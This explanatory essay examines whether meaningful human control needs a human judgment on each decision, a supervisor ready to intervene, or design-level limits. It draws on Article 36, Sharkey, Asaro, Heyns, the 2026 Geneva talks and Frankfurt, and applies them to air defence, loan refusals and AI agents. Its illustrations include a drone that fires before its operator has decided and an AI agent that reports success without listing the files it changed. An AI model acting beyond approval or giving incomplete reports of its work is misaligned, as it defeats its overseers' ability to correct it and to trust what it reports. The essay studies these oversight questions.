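# Does meaningful human control need a human judgment on each decision, or a supervisor ready to intervene?

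## What the disagreement is about

Human control over an automated system is meaningful when it is more than a formality. Hardly anyone who writes about autonomous weapons argues for doing without meaningful control, and many people also want it for programs that decide on loans or act on a user's computer. They disagree about what it requires, and in particular about whether a system was under human control if a supervisor could have stopped it but never did.

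People disagree about whether a system is under meaningful human control when a supervisor watches it and can intervene. Some say it is not, because nobody considers the system's actions before it takes them. Others say it is, provided that the supervisor has real power to stop it. Still others focus on whoever designed the system, tested it and decided where it could run. The argument is most developed for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It arises wherever a machine takes consequential actions, meaning actions that can seriously harm someone or cannot easily be undone.

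Three cases illustrate the question. An air-defence battery guards a base against missiles. In automatic mode, its computer identifies incoming objects and fires interceptors at them unless the operator stops it within seconds. A bank's program scores a loan application, refuses it and sends the letter without an employee reading the file, though the bank can change the program or switch it off. An AI agent, software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, changes files and sends messages on its user's behalf while the user watches or does something else.

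A mistaken interception can kill an aircrew. An applicant can lose a house because of a mistaken refusal, and the bank can't restore it by reversing the decision. Whether the agent's mistake can be undone depends on the step. The user can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 the British government told parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, doubted that the promise meant much. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, compared the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the controlling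 system applied the legal tests properly. The promise and the note are consistent only if "human control" is taken to require very little.

Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and named three things that this requires, at a minimum:

- Information. The operator and the people planning the attack need to know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, at once and over time.
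- Action. Starting the attack should take a positive act by a human operator.
- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The paper conceded that somebody will always set some parameters for a weapon's mission, but said that this alone is clearly not enough. It also accepted that an individual attack may include several target objects, and later writers have relied heavily on this concession.

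The phrase had appeared earlier, in writing on robotic warfare from 2001–2002, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, but they credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. They also think its vagueness helped it spread, since states that agreed on little else could all support it. Heather Roff, who worked on the concept with Article 36's Richard Moyes, goes further in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, saying that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

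UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to shorten "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". That left it unclear whether humans were to control weapon systems, the critical functions of those systems, or each attack. For example, an officer who can switch off an air-defence battery controls the weapon in one reasonable sense, but may never have considered any individual interception.

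### Loops and levels

Engineers describe the human role by where the person stands relative to a machine's decision loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives typical definitions. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it, which suits decisions that come far apart, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person monitors its status and guides it; in the debate over weapons, this means the system acts unless the person stops it. Hobbs and Li recommend this arrangement where people may be too slow to approve each step. With a human out of the loop, the system works alone after, at most, some initial guidance.

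The vocabulary describes the person's position but not what the person knows or does there. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives an example that writers have repeated since: a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but does not exercise meaningful control.

Noel Sharkey, a University of Sheffield researcher who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted a finer scale. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he reframed the question of whether a weapon is autonomous as one about levels of human supervision. The second column below follows the wording of his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He made the scale for weapons, so the last two columns extend it by analogy.

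| Level | Sharkey's scale for weapons | Air-defence battery | Credit decision | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before initiating any attack | The operator studies a track and decides to fire | A loan officer reads the file and decides | The user decides on each change and has the agent make it |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | The computer lists tracks and the operator picks one | A program sets out possible decisions and the officer picks one | The agent drafts several messages and the user picks one |
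| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | The computer picks a track and waits for consent | The program proposes a refusal and the officer confirms it | The agent asks permission before each step |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto | Automatic mode, with an operator at the console | The refusal goes out tonight unless the officer pulls it | The agent acts while the user watches and can interrupt |
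| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement | Automatic mode, with nobody at the console | The program refuses and sends the letter | The agent works overnight |

The battery in automatic mode belongs at level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini put three such real systems there, the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, although they changed the level's definition slightly. In their version, the supervisor can override the weapon, but they do not say how long the supervisor has to do so. The credit refusal belongs at level 5. A complaints desk does not raise it to level 4, because a clerk who reopens the file after the letter has gone out is too late to prevent the refusal and can only correct it. The agent is harder to place because it can pass through three levels in an afternoon, as its user approves the first dozen steps one by one, then lets it run and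 watches, then leaves it unattended.

Sharkey draws the line between levels 2 and 3, not between levels 3 and 4, where the person moves from in the loop to on it. Level 1 is his ideal, and level 2 is acceptable if the person really deliberates about the options. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which people working at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. His evidence against level 4 is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want levels 1 and 2 as the default, but they would let states agree on exceptions. They think level 4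 might be acceptable for weapons that defend occupied sites and vehicles, but they rule out level 5.

### Three rival requirements

A person's place on the scale does not settle whether there is control, so the rival positions need names of their own.

Per-decision judgment means that a person considers each action before the system takes it, with the information, time and authority to refuse it. Having a human in the loop is not enough, because a user who clicks "allow" on an AI agent's fortieth request without reading it has approved the action without judging it.

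Standing readiness is the state of a supervisor who does not routinely intervene but could do so effectively if needed. An operator can be "on the loop" without being ready, for example if they have a veto button but no time to understand the screen.

People exercise design-level control before the system operates, by choosing what it may do, how to test it and where to use it. Many of these choices are operating limits, which restrict where the system works, how long it runs, which kinds of target or task it may take on and how many actions it may take.

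People who reject the demand for a human judgment on each decision defend two different views, though the debate often groups them together. Some think control comes from a supervisor ready to intervene, and others think it comes from the weapon's design. These views conflict when a weapon has no supervisor. Article 36's test case was the sensor-fused munition, a shell or bomb that searches a patch of ground for something like the heat of a vehicle engine and strikes the first match. A commander picks the patch shortly before launch. After that, nobody can influence what the munition hits, which could be a tank or a school bus. If this weapon is under human control, that control comes entirely from choices made before launch about the target settings, the size of the area and the short time the sensors run. Article 36 accepted that a small, fixed area and a short window can let a commander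 foresee what else is at risk, but warned that the area and the window would both grow as the technology improved.

British ministers have relied on the same kind of control for air defence. In June 2013, a minister told the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters of that mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). That statement would be true even if nobody were at the battery's console while it was running. It would also be true of the bank's program, because somebody chose its thresholds.

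Roff holds a strong form of the design-level view. She writes that human control is a set of processes and rules, and has never meant direct physical control of a weapon, which nobody has after release, whether the weapon is a sling or a missile. She finds talk of "the loop" unhelpful. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2016 briefing for diplomats that she wrote with Moyes, does list a potential for timely intervention among the elements of control, but it adds that another system or process could intervene. On that account, a live supervisor is one option among several. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have a related account with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its outcomes must lead back to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility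 (tracing). Amoroso and Tamburrini accept some level 4 systems but think that planning alone gives up too much control. They criticize the Dutch government's idea of control in a "wider loop", where commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. A weapon that loiters for a long time can still be active after the conditions under which the commander released it have changed, and by then nobody can call it off.

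An imagined strike shows how much the three requirements differ. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a drone that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks for permission to fire. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating, but the drone fires anyway and kills six noncombatants. For anyone who requires per-decision judgment, the strike fails the test because the drone fired before the operator had decided. Someone who requires standing readiness would need to know whether fifteen seconds was enough to assess the strike and whether a refusal would have stopped the drone. Trabucco thinks it is wrong to ask only about the operator. She would also ask about the developers and the planner who had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. She doubts that supervision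 alone amounts to meaningful control, so design-level control and standing readiness can conflict as well as complement each other.

Governments have disagreed over the same question, sometimes over the order of two words. In September 2026 a group of experts from states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, finished three years of talks in Geneva. Their draft had referred to "human judgment and control". The final text has "control and human judgment", an order that the United States wanted and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported. According to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean account of the talks, Egypt objected that putting control first would let a state claim to comply merely by fitting the machine with safety devices. Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence saying that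 human beings, however they exercise control, must judge what measures are needed to comply with international humanitarian law and carry them out. That law governs armed conflict and includes duties to spare civilians, avoid excessive harm to them and take precautions. The added sentence requires judgment about measures but not plainly about each attack, so a supporter of design-level control could readily accept it. Türkiye said, in a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

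Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the text dropped its references to design and development, so it isn't a simple win for design-level control either. In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to write an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference left open whether the instrument will be binding.

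### Four questions

Underneath the wording, the camps part on four questions.

One point of dispute is whether a single judgment can cover many actions. The officer who puts the battery into automatic mode for an hour has clearly made a decision, but people disagree about whether it counts as a decision on each interception during that hour or only on using automatic mode for the hour.

Part of the disagreement is about whether people can judge every action when the volume is high. If the bank handles thousands of applications a day, a rule that an officer must consider each refusal could lead officers to judge every case, or just to sign the refusals without considering them.

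The disagreement is about whether a supervisor who rarely intervenes can still do so when needed. Having a supervisor on standby does no good if that person has stopped paying attention by the time a rare bad track appears, or notices it but cannot work out what is wrong before the interceptor launches.

One question is whether human judgment matters apart from its results. Suppose the bank's program rejected fewer creditworthy applicants than its loan officers do. Anyone who still wanted an officer to read the file would have to explain what the bank owes the applicant besides an accurate answer.

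## The case for a human judgment on every consequential action

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, defends a very strict version of the demand for per-decision judgment. He, Noel Sharkey and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and wrote in its mission statement that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that a treaty should create a legal duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Such a treaty would ban a way of deciding to use weapons, whereas earlier arms treaties banned particular weapons because of their effects.

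Campaigners against autonomous weapons first called for a ban and later asked for meaningful human control. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* describes this change as smaller than it seems, because some of the older arguments for a ban imply a very strict reading of meaningful human control. Asaro, for example, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can start using lethal force without a specific, conscious and deliberate human decision, so banning such weapons amounts to requiring a human judgment each time.

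Asaro also rejects supervision as a middle position. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps, which are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If a machine targets or engages without direct human control, Asaro counts the weapon as autonomous, even when a supervisor is watching. By that test, the air-defence battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon. But he left room for negotiators to debate exemptions for borderline cases, such as anti-ballistic missile defences.

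### The argument from context

Asaro's main legal argument has four steps:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts about the target and its surroundings at the time of the attack.
2. Nobody can write rules beforehand that anticipate all of those facts and settle how much each one matters.
3. So somebody has to weigh the facts when they arise.
4. That somebody has to be a person.

The best support for the claim about timing is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Its proportionality rule forbids launching an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a commander plans at noon to destroy an empty bridge because enemy tanks are due to cross it that night. By four o'clock, the tanks have taken another route and families are walking across the bridge. The coordinates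 haven't changed, but the attack now has little military value and would kill dozens of civilians.

A program could perhaps count the people on the bridge. It would also need values for how much the bridge matters to the campaign that afternoon and how many deaths that could justify. Asaro argues that nobody can look these values up, because people partly set them while making the judgment.

Article 57 of the Protocol adds duties of precaution. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They or others must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A commander can do much of the checking in advance, but the duty to call off an attack depends on what somebody learns later. It can protect civilians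 only if someone is in a position to learn it.

To show that rules don't settle every case, Asaro points to how the law treats civilians who join the fighting. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has published guidance on when that happens. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. It must cause the harm directly, in one causal step, and it must be designed to help one side by harming the other. A sensor could record the same muzzle flash from a sniper as from a civilian who fires at soldiers to stop them from murdering his family. The civilian's act fails the last test, because it defends people against unlawful violence.

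Asaro points out that the Red Cross published guidelines to help a person through layers of interpretation, rather than trying to write a sorting rule. He contrasts this with chess, where the rules determine which moves are legal and players don't have to interpret them. In war, the information, its quality and the competing interpretations of it can all change within a day.

*Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, explains that when autonomous weapons attack people, sensors collect data and algorithms classify it according to target profiles that somebody encoded earlier. The people who ordered the attack have not specified when or where the force will land. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought this was the root of the problem. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he wrote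 that developing such weapons means deciding to kill people "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios". The person who activates the weapon can't know all the circumstances of the attack, because some of them haven't arisen yet.

One complaint about rules is that the facts can change after somebody writes the rule, as they did at the bridge. Another is that a rule can be too coarse even when the facts stay the same. Only the second complaint applies to the bank. Its program might refuse anyone whose income fell by a third last year, including a woman whose income fell because she took six months off to have a baby and who is now back on full salary. Nothing changes between the scoring and the letter, but whoever chose the threshold was not thinking of cases like hers, and an officer who read her file would probably notice the problem.

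Asaro extends the argument beyond killing, and wants humans to decide on evictions, foreclosures and refusals of healthcare too. He bases this on due process, which he understands as a person's right to question a rule, to question whether it fits their case, and to appeal to another person's understanding.

An AI agent can run into both problems. A user might tell it to send a contract at five o'clock, which is a sensible instruction until the client writes at four to say that the deal is off. The same user might tell the agent to delete old drafts without realising that one is the only surviving copy of a signed agreement.

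### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

Surrender is the clearest case for the argument from context. Under Article 41 of the Protocol, nobody may attack a person whom they recognise, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. This covers anyone who is in the enemy's hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious or badly wounded. He keeps the protection only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

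A soldier can therefore go from lawful target to protected person in a second, while his uniform, position and even his rifle stay the same. No single gesture marks the change, since he may raise both hands, wave a shirt, throw down his weapon or lie flat. A programmer can list these gestures, but the list would not cover a man with a broken arm who raises only one hand. Wounds are even harder to interpret. A soldier lying motionless behind a wall may be unconscious, or he may be taking aim. One who crawls towards a rifle may want the rifle or the medical kit beside it.

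Surrender is a strong example because an earlier judgment could not have covered it. The officer who activated the weapon at dawn may have been careful, well informed and right about everything she considered, but she could not have judged whether this soldier was surrendering at noon, because he had not yet tried to.

The example is a weaker argument against weapons that attack only objects. A missile can't surrender, so an air-defence operator never has to judge whether it is surrendering. The operator still has to decide whether the object on the screen is a missile, and the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft got that wrong. But a good enough sensor might identify the object without anyone having to interpret its behaviour.

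### Why a person has to weigh the facts

The arguments from surrender and proportionality show that the situation must be assessed close to the time of the attack, but not that a human must assess it. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for diplomats at the UN weapons talks, Suchman (2016) examined what situational awareness requires of humans, machines and combinations of the two. If a machine met those requirements, the argument from context alone would give no reason to add a person.

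Asaro doubted that a machine could meet it. He was responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed translating the law of war and a mission's orders into programmed constraints, with an "ethical governor" to block any action that broke them. Asaro answered that human judgment exceeds any system of fixed rules, and he described autonomous systems as following almost entirely fixed instructions. This part of his case is weaker now because developers train many systems on examples rather than writing rules for them, and only testing can show how well those systems interpret an ambiguous scene. Sharkey made a more cautious claim in 2016. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to create a weapon that complies with the law in general, and that there is less room for conjecture about technologies of violence than about civilian ones. His claim supports waiting for proof that a weapon can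 comply, which could in principle arrive.

Heyns thought that learning systems posed a particular problem because they can change their behaviour with experience. Two weapons of the same model can come to respond differently, and the person who launches one may be unable to foresee what it will do. He used this point to dispute the suggestion that computers would kill less arbitrarily than people because they are consistent. Even if a computer gives the same answer to the same input, exactly the same situation seldom occurs twice in war.

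Asaro's other reason does not depend on what machines can do. He reads the law of war as addressed to human beings. On this reading, combatants have a duty to deliberate about the deaths and property damage an attack will cause, and getting the right result is not enough to fulfill it. A juror who decides by tossing a coin has not done her job, even if the verdict is correct. Asaro finds the same expectation among soldiers. He quotes Brian Burridge, a senior British air force commander during the Iraq war, who wrote that the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment of proportionality.

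Asaro also relies on how armies delegate authority. A general can delegate a decision to a colonel, and the colonel to a captain, because each subordinate is a responsible person whose conduct the superior must oversee. A machine isn't responsible for anything, so Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate the decision to it. Heyns makes a similar argument from human rights law, which forbids taking life arbitrarily. He argues that people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate that authority to a machine.

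Asaro accepts that this makes the machine's accuracy irrelevant to whether it may decide. If a program became better than any soldier at telling civilians from fighters, he would have it advise the soldier.

Heller (2023, *Harvard National Security Journal*) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller cites decades of psychological research on bias, emotion and physical limits, and expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have. Asaro's advisory program would partly address this objection by giving the soldier most of the machine's information. But the soldier can reject good advice. If he is wrong more often than the program when they disagree, keeping him in charge will lead to more deaths, and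 Asaro's position requires accepting those deaths.

Supporters also appeal to dignity and responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) connects dignity to machines' inability to comprehend the value of a life. The argument from responsibility is that a person who made a decision can answer for it.

### The comparison with mandatory death sentences

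Heyns compares the programmer of an autonomous weapon with a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory. The legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge can't consider whether a particular person should. Heyns notes that human rights lawyers widely regard such laws as violations of the right to life, even where the death penalty is otherwise legal.

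The facts of *Woodson v. North Carolina*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case, show what a mandatory sentence can leave out. Four men robbed a convenience store, and one of them killed the cashier. Prosecution witnesses said that James Tyrone Woodson had been drinking heavily that day and that, to sober him up and make him come along, Luby Waxton hit him in the face and threatened to kill him. They said Woodson waited in the car with a rifle while Waxton went inside and shot the cashier. Waxton said another robber, Leonard Tucker, fired the shots.

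North Carolina treated any killing during a robbery as first-degree murder, and death was the only sentence for that crime. Woodson and Waxton were both sentenced to death. Tucker, who had gone into the store and carried out the money, testified for the prosecution, pleaded guilty to lesser offences and was sentenced to twenty to thirty years.

North Carolina had made the sentence mandatory because the Supreme Court, in 1972, had rejected death sentences that juries imposed at their unguided discretion. The Court overturned the mandatory sentences too, by five votes to four. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens wrote that the law treated convicted people "as members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They held that whoever imposes a death sentence must first consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. Because they found the procedure unconstitutional,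 they did not have to decide whether execution would have been too harsh for Woodson's part in the robbery.

North Carolina's legislators had made a human judgment about how to punish murder, but the three justices held that it could not replace a judgment about Woodson himself. Someone who demands a human judgment on each decision makes the same argument about a commander who approves a target profile. Nobody has decided about the person the weapon finds, because the commander decided only about a category of people.

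The justices' history of mandatory death sentences also shows that even the most rigid law depended on twelve jurors who could refuse to convict. American juries disliked these sentences almost from the beginning, and they often acquitted people who were plainly guilty because a conviction meant death. States tried narrowing the definition of capital murder, but juries kept refusing to convict. Tennessee gave its juries a choice of sentence in 1838, and other states followed.

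When an autonomous weapon fires, no one judges, as a jury might, whether the rule should lead to a killing in that case. Heyns recalls Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came across a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. He escorted it to safety instead, whereas an autonomous weapon with a target profile for enemy bombers would have fired.

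*Woodson* is limited as legal authority. Only three justices signed the reasoning about individual consideration. Two more voted to overturn the sentences because they thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. The three also confined their argument to death sentences, calling individual sentencing for other crimes enlightened policy rather than a constitutional requirement, so the case would be of little help to a rejected loan applicant. They left open whether death could be mandatory for a very narrow category, such as murder by a prisoner already serving life. And they criticised North Carolina for giving juries no standards, so they wanted juries to use judgment guided by rules.

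A bigger difference between a courtroom and a battlefield is that a court punishes people for what they did. In war, soldiers may attack an enemy soldier because he belongs to the other side's forces, without considering his character or record. So *Woodson* can't show that every soldier is owed an individual verdict, but it does support the narrower claim that when a decision is irreversible and the facts that matter vary within a category, deciding about the category is not enough. In war, those facts include whether a soldier is surrendering but not whether he was forced to enlist.

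### What separates a judgment from a button press

Asaro describes a poorly trained operator who sees a list of targets streaming on a screen and has to verify each one and press a button to authorise the attack. With too little time and information, he writes, such a person "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro requires time to deliberate, suitable training, good information and accountability for the result.

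Asaro accepts that soldiers already make decisions under worse conditions than these, and says that we rightly make allowances for them. But he does not think that allowances for people under duress should become the standard for designing weapons. He argues that an engineer who builds a system that forces people to decide in a rush has acted irresponsibly before anyone fires.

Sharkey explains the operator's problem with a distinction from psychology between fast, automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning, which they use to make a diplomatic decision. Stress or pressure for a quick answer easily disrupts slow reasoning. When people reason fast, they suppress doubt, make up a coherent story from fragments, tend to accept whatever a computer suggests, and ignore missing evidence. In one of his examples, an observer sees people loading muckrakes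 onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles. In another, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy fighter, but a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

Sharkey concludes that a commander or operator needs five things:

- full awareness of the target area when they start a specific attack
- the ability to notice and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate
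- active mental participation in the attack
- enough time to deliberate about the target, about whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and about the likely incidental and accidental effects
- a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

The need for an operator to be aware of the area and of changes in it follows directly from the argument from context, because these facts decide whether the attack is lawful. Deliberation would let the observer in Sharkey's example ask why a man is shooting and look for the wolf. The power to abort lets an operator carry out the duty in Article 57 to call off an attack. Without it, an operator who notices children entering the target area after launch could not protect them.

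The conditions apply to other systems with small changes. A loan officer who sees only a score and a "confirm" button has not judged the application. She needs the file, enough time to read it and the authority to approve a loan the program would refuse. If her manager reprimands her each time she departs from the score, she has little authority in practice. Similarly, a user can't judge an AI agent's request to "run the cleanup script" unless the request lists the files the script will delete.

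Sharkey's further objection to a timed veto is that the weapon fires if the operator is unsure and does nothing, a problem that would remain even if the operator were alert and quick. He argues that this undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. A clear example is the rule in Protocol I that attackers must treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. If the weapon needs approval first, it does not fire when an unsure operator does nothing.

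This is a good reason to prefer approval when the weapon's targets are people, but a weaker one for the air-defence battery, where a missile may kill people on the base while the operator hesitates.

### How close to the act must the decision be?

Sharkey asks for full awareness at the time of a specific attack, and many ordinary attacks would fail that test. Gunners fire at places they can't see. A submarine crew may launch a cruise missile that takes an hour to reach a radar station, and nobody on board could accept a guard's surrender. Lawyers don't usually consider such attacks unlawful for that reason.

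A serious objection is that the duties in Article 57 bind people who plan or decide on an attack, but the Protocol sets no maximum time or distance between the decision and the impact. Asaro may be right that only people can bear these duties, but it doesn't follow that they must bear them at the last moment. A commander who approves a target profile, chooses an area and activates a weapon has also decided on an attack, so the law binds her too. Her critics need to explain why her decision comes too early and the submarine captain's does not.

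Some people on Asaro's side of the debate concede part of this. Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". In their briefing for diplomats, Roff and Moyes leave open how far away in time or distance a person can be and still have control, and the UN negotiators have not settled the question since.

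The best reply comes from a condition in the same briefing, that a person must start the technology "while the contextual information they are acting upon is still relevant". On this view, the facts that made the attack lawful must still hold when the weapon strikes, however many minutes have passed. A radar station stays where it is, and the captain may have good reason to think that it will still be military and isolated in an hour. But a commander might send a weapon to circle above a road for six hours and destroy any military truck it finds. At launch, she has no facts about the truck it will find in the fifth hour, or about who will be standing next to it, so she hasn't made a judgment about that truck that could go out of date.

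So the law limits the gap between decision and impact, even though no article states a figure. People must verify the target, weigh the harm and call off the attack if the facts change, which they can do only while they have the facts or can get them. The reply is stronger because the law requires commanders to do what is "feasible". The captain may be unable to watch the radar station or recall the missile, but if the circling weapon sends back video and can be ordered to stop, checking each truck is feasible and the commander must do it. It would be strange if a manufacturer could lighten that duty by removing the video link.

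The reply does not fully support Asaro's requirement of a human judgment in "each and every case". When the facts are stable, one judgment can cover several actions, such as firing ten shells at the same ammunition depot. It might also cover running an air-defence battery in automatic mode for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, if the operator knows that no airliner is due, but it would not cover running the battery all night beneath a busy air route. An argument for judging each of the ten shells separately has to rely on something other than context, such as Asaro's claim about delegation.

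The bank's program went wrong because the employee who chose the income threshold knew nothing about the woman returning from parental leave, not because the facts had changed since he chose it. Shortening the time between his decision and her refusal would therefore not help her. Somebody would have to read her file to find out that the rule did not fit her case.

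## The case for a supervisor who stands ready to intervene

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver never touches the controls because he is content with the car's speed and direction. Gravity moves the car, but Frankfurt holds that the driver guides it: "What counts is that he was prepared to intervene if necessary", and that he could have done so more or less effectively. The example is a starting point for arguing that a supervisor can control an automated system without judging each of its actions.

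Frankfurt was writing about human action. Many philosophers held that a movement is an action if the right beliefs and desires cause it. Donald Davidson, who founded the modern version of that theory, described a difficult case for it. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. Wanting this unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the movement he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes cases like this to show that there is no action without control. Frankfurt thought so too, and concluded that whether a person is acting depends on whether they are guiding the movement as it happens, not on the movement's history.

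If the history doesn't matter, perhaps it also doesn't matter whether gravity, an engine or a computer is moving the car. The argument for standing readiness then goes as follows:

1. A person who is prepared to intervene in a process, and could do so effectively, guides it even if she never intervenes.
2. It makes no difference what started the process or what keeps it going.
3. A computer that selects and carries out actions is one of the things that can keep a process going.
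4. So a supervisor who is prepared to intervene in an automated system, and could do so effectively, guides it even if she never intervenes.
5. Guidance of this kind is more than nominal, because she would have changed the outcome if she had seen a reason to.
6. So the system is under meaningful human control, although nobody has judged each of its actions.

Frankfurt's example of the driver supports premise 1, and he says something close to premise 2 about the movements of a person's body. Premise 3 is an extension that he did not make.

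The law of war partly supports this argument. Article 57 includes a duty to call off an unlawful attack, and a supervisor can fulfil it by watching the attack and being able to stop it, without repeatedly deciding that it should continue. If an attack on a bridge is planned at noon and families walk onto the bridge at four o'clock, a supervisor with a video link can see them, but the person who planned the attack can't. However, Article 57 also requires people to verify the target beforehand, and standing ready to intervene does not meet that requirement.

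### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied a similar arrangement in machines and called it supervisory control. A person plans a task and from time to time gives a computer goals and instructions, which it carries out using its own sensors and motors. The person monitors its work, intervenes when necessary and learns from what happened. Sheridan worked on undersea robots, where slow communication can make it impractical to steer every movement from a distance.

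Sheridan also distinguished shared control, in which the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. Under traded control, the operator delegates a task, supervises it and occasionally takes over. A supervisor who never needs to take over is the closest match to Frankfurt's driver. Some American states require autonomous vehicles to have safety drivers, who play a similar role. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, class the power to override a machine's decision as direct control and contrast it with indirect control, the level of trust people can have in the machine's performance.

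The philosopher Alfred Mele objected to Frankfurt that the driver can't be satisfied with the car's motion unless he has some desire or intention about it. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home, and may leave the controls alone because coasting is taking him there. By the same reasoning, the battery's operator might intend only to keep missiles off the base, and have no particular intention about the object the computer is tracking.

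Supporters of standing readiness need something like Di Nucci's answer. An operator who considers every track and lets each interception go ahead, with enough information, time and authority to refuse it, meets the demand for a judgment on each decision, even if she never presses an approval button. The two views disagree only about actions that nobody considers, so the case for standing readiness has to work for a supervisor who has a general aim but no opinion about most of what the machine does.

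### What readiness requires

Frankfurt's driver must be prepared to intervene and in a position to do so effectively. We can see what these two requirements include by taking things away from him one at a time.

| Condition | The driver lacks it if | The battery's operator lacks it if | The AI agent's user lacks it if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | fog hides the road | her screen shows tracks but not what the computer took them for | the agent reports success without listing the files it changed |
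| Competence | he never learned to drive | she can't recognise a faulty identification | he can't read the code that the agent is running |
| Time | a child runs out two metres ahead | the interceptor launches before she can check the track | the email leaves before he can read it |
| Working means | the brakes have failed | her stop command does not reach the launcher | the stop button works only after the current task ends |
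| Authority | the car's owner has forbidden him to brake | only an absent superior may stop a launch | his manager has forbidden him to interrupt the agent |
| Willingness | he is too angry to brake for anyone | she would never overrule the computer | he has resolved to let the agent finish, whatever it does |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* why a person's presence is not enough for meaningful control. The person may be able to influence part of a process but not the part that matters most morally, or may have too little information or too few options. Even someone whose actions do affect the outcome may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly, or may not understand what the system can do.

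Their point about options applies to any supervisor who has only a veto. The coasting driver can brake, turn or accelerate, but an operator who can stop a launch and can't order one can correct only one kind of mistake. She can stop the computer from firing at an airliner it has mistaken for a missile, but she can't order it to fire at a missile it has mistaken for an airliner.

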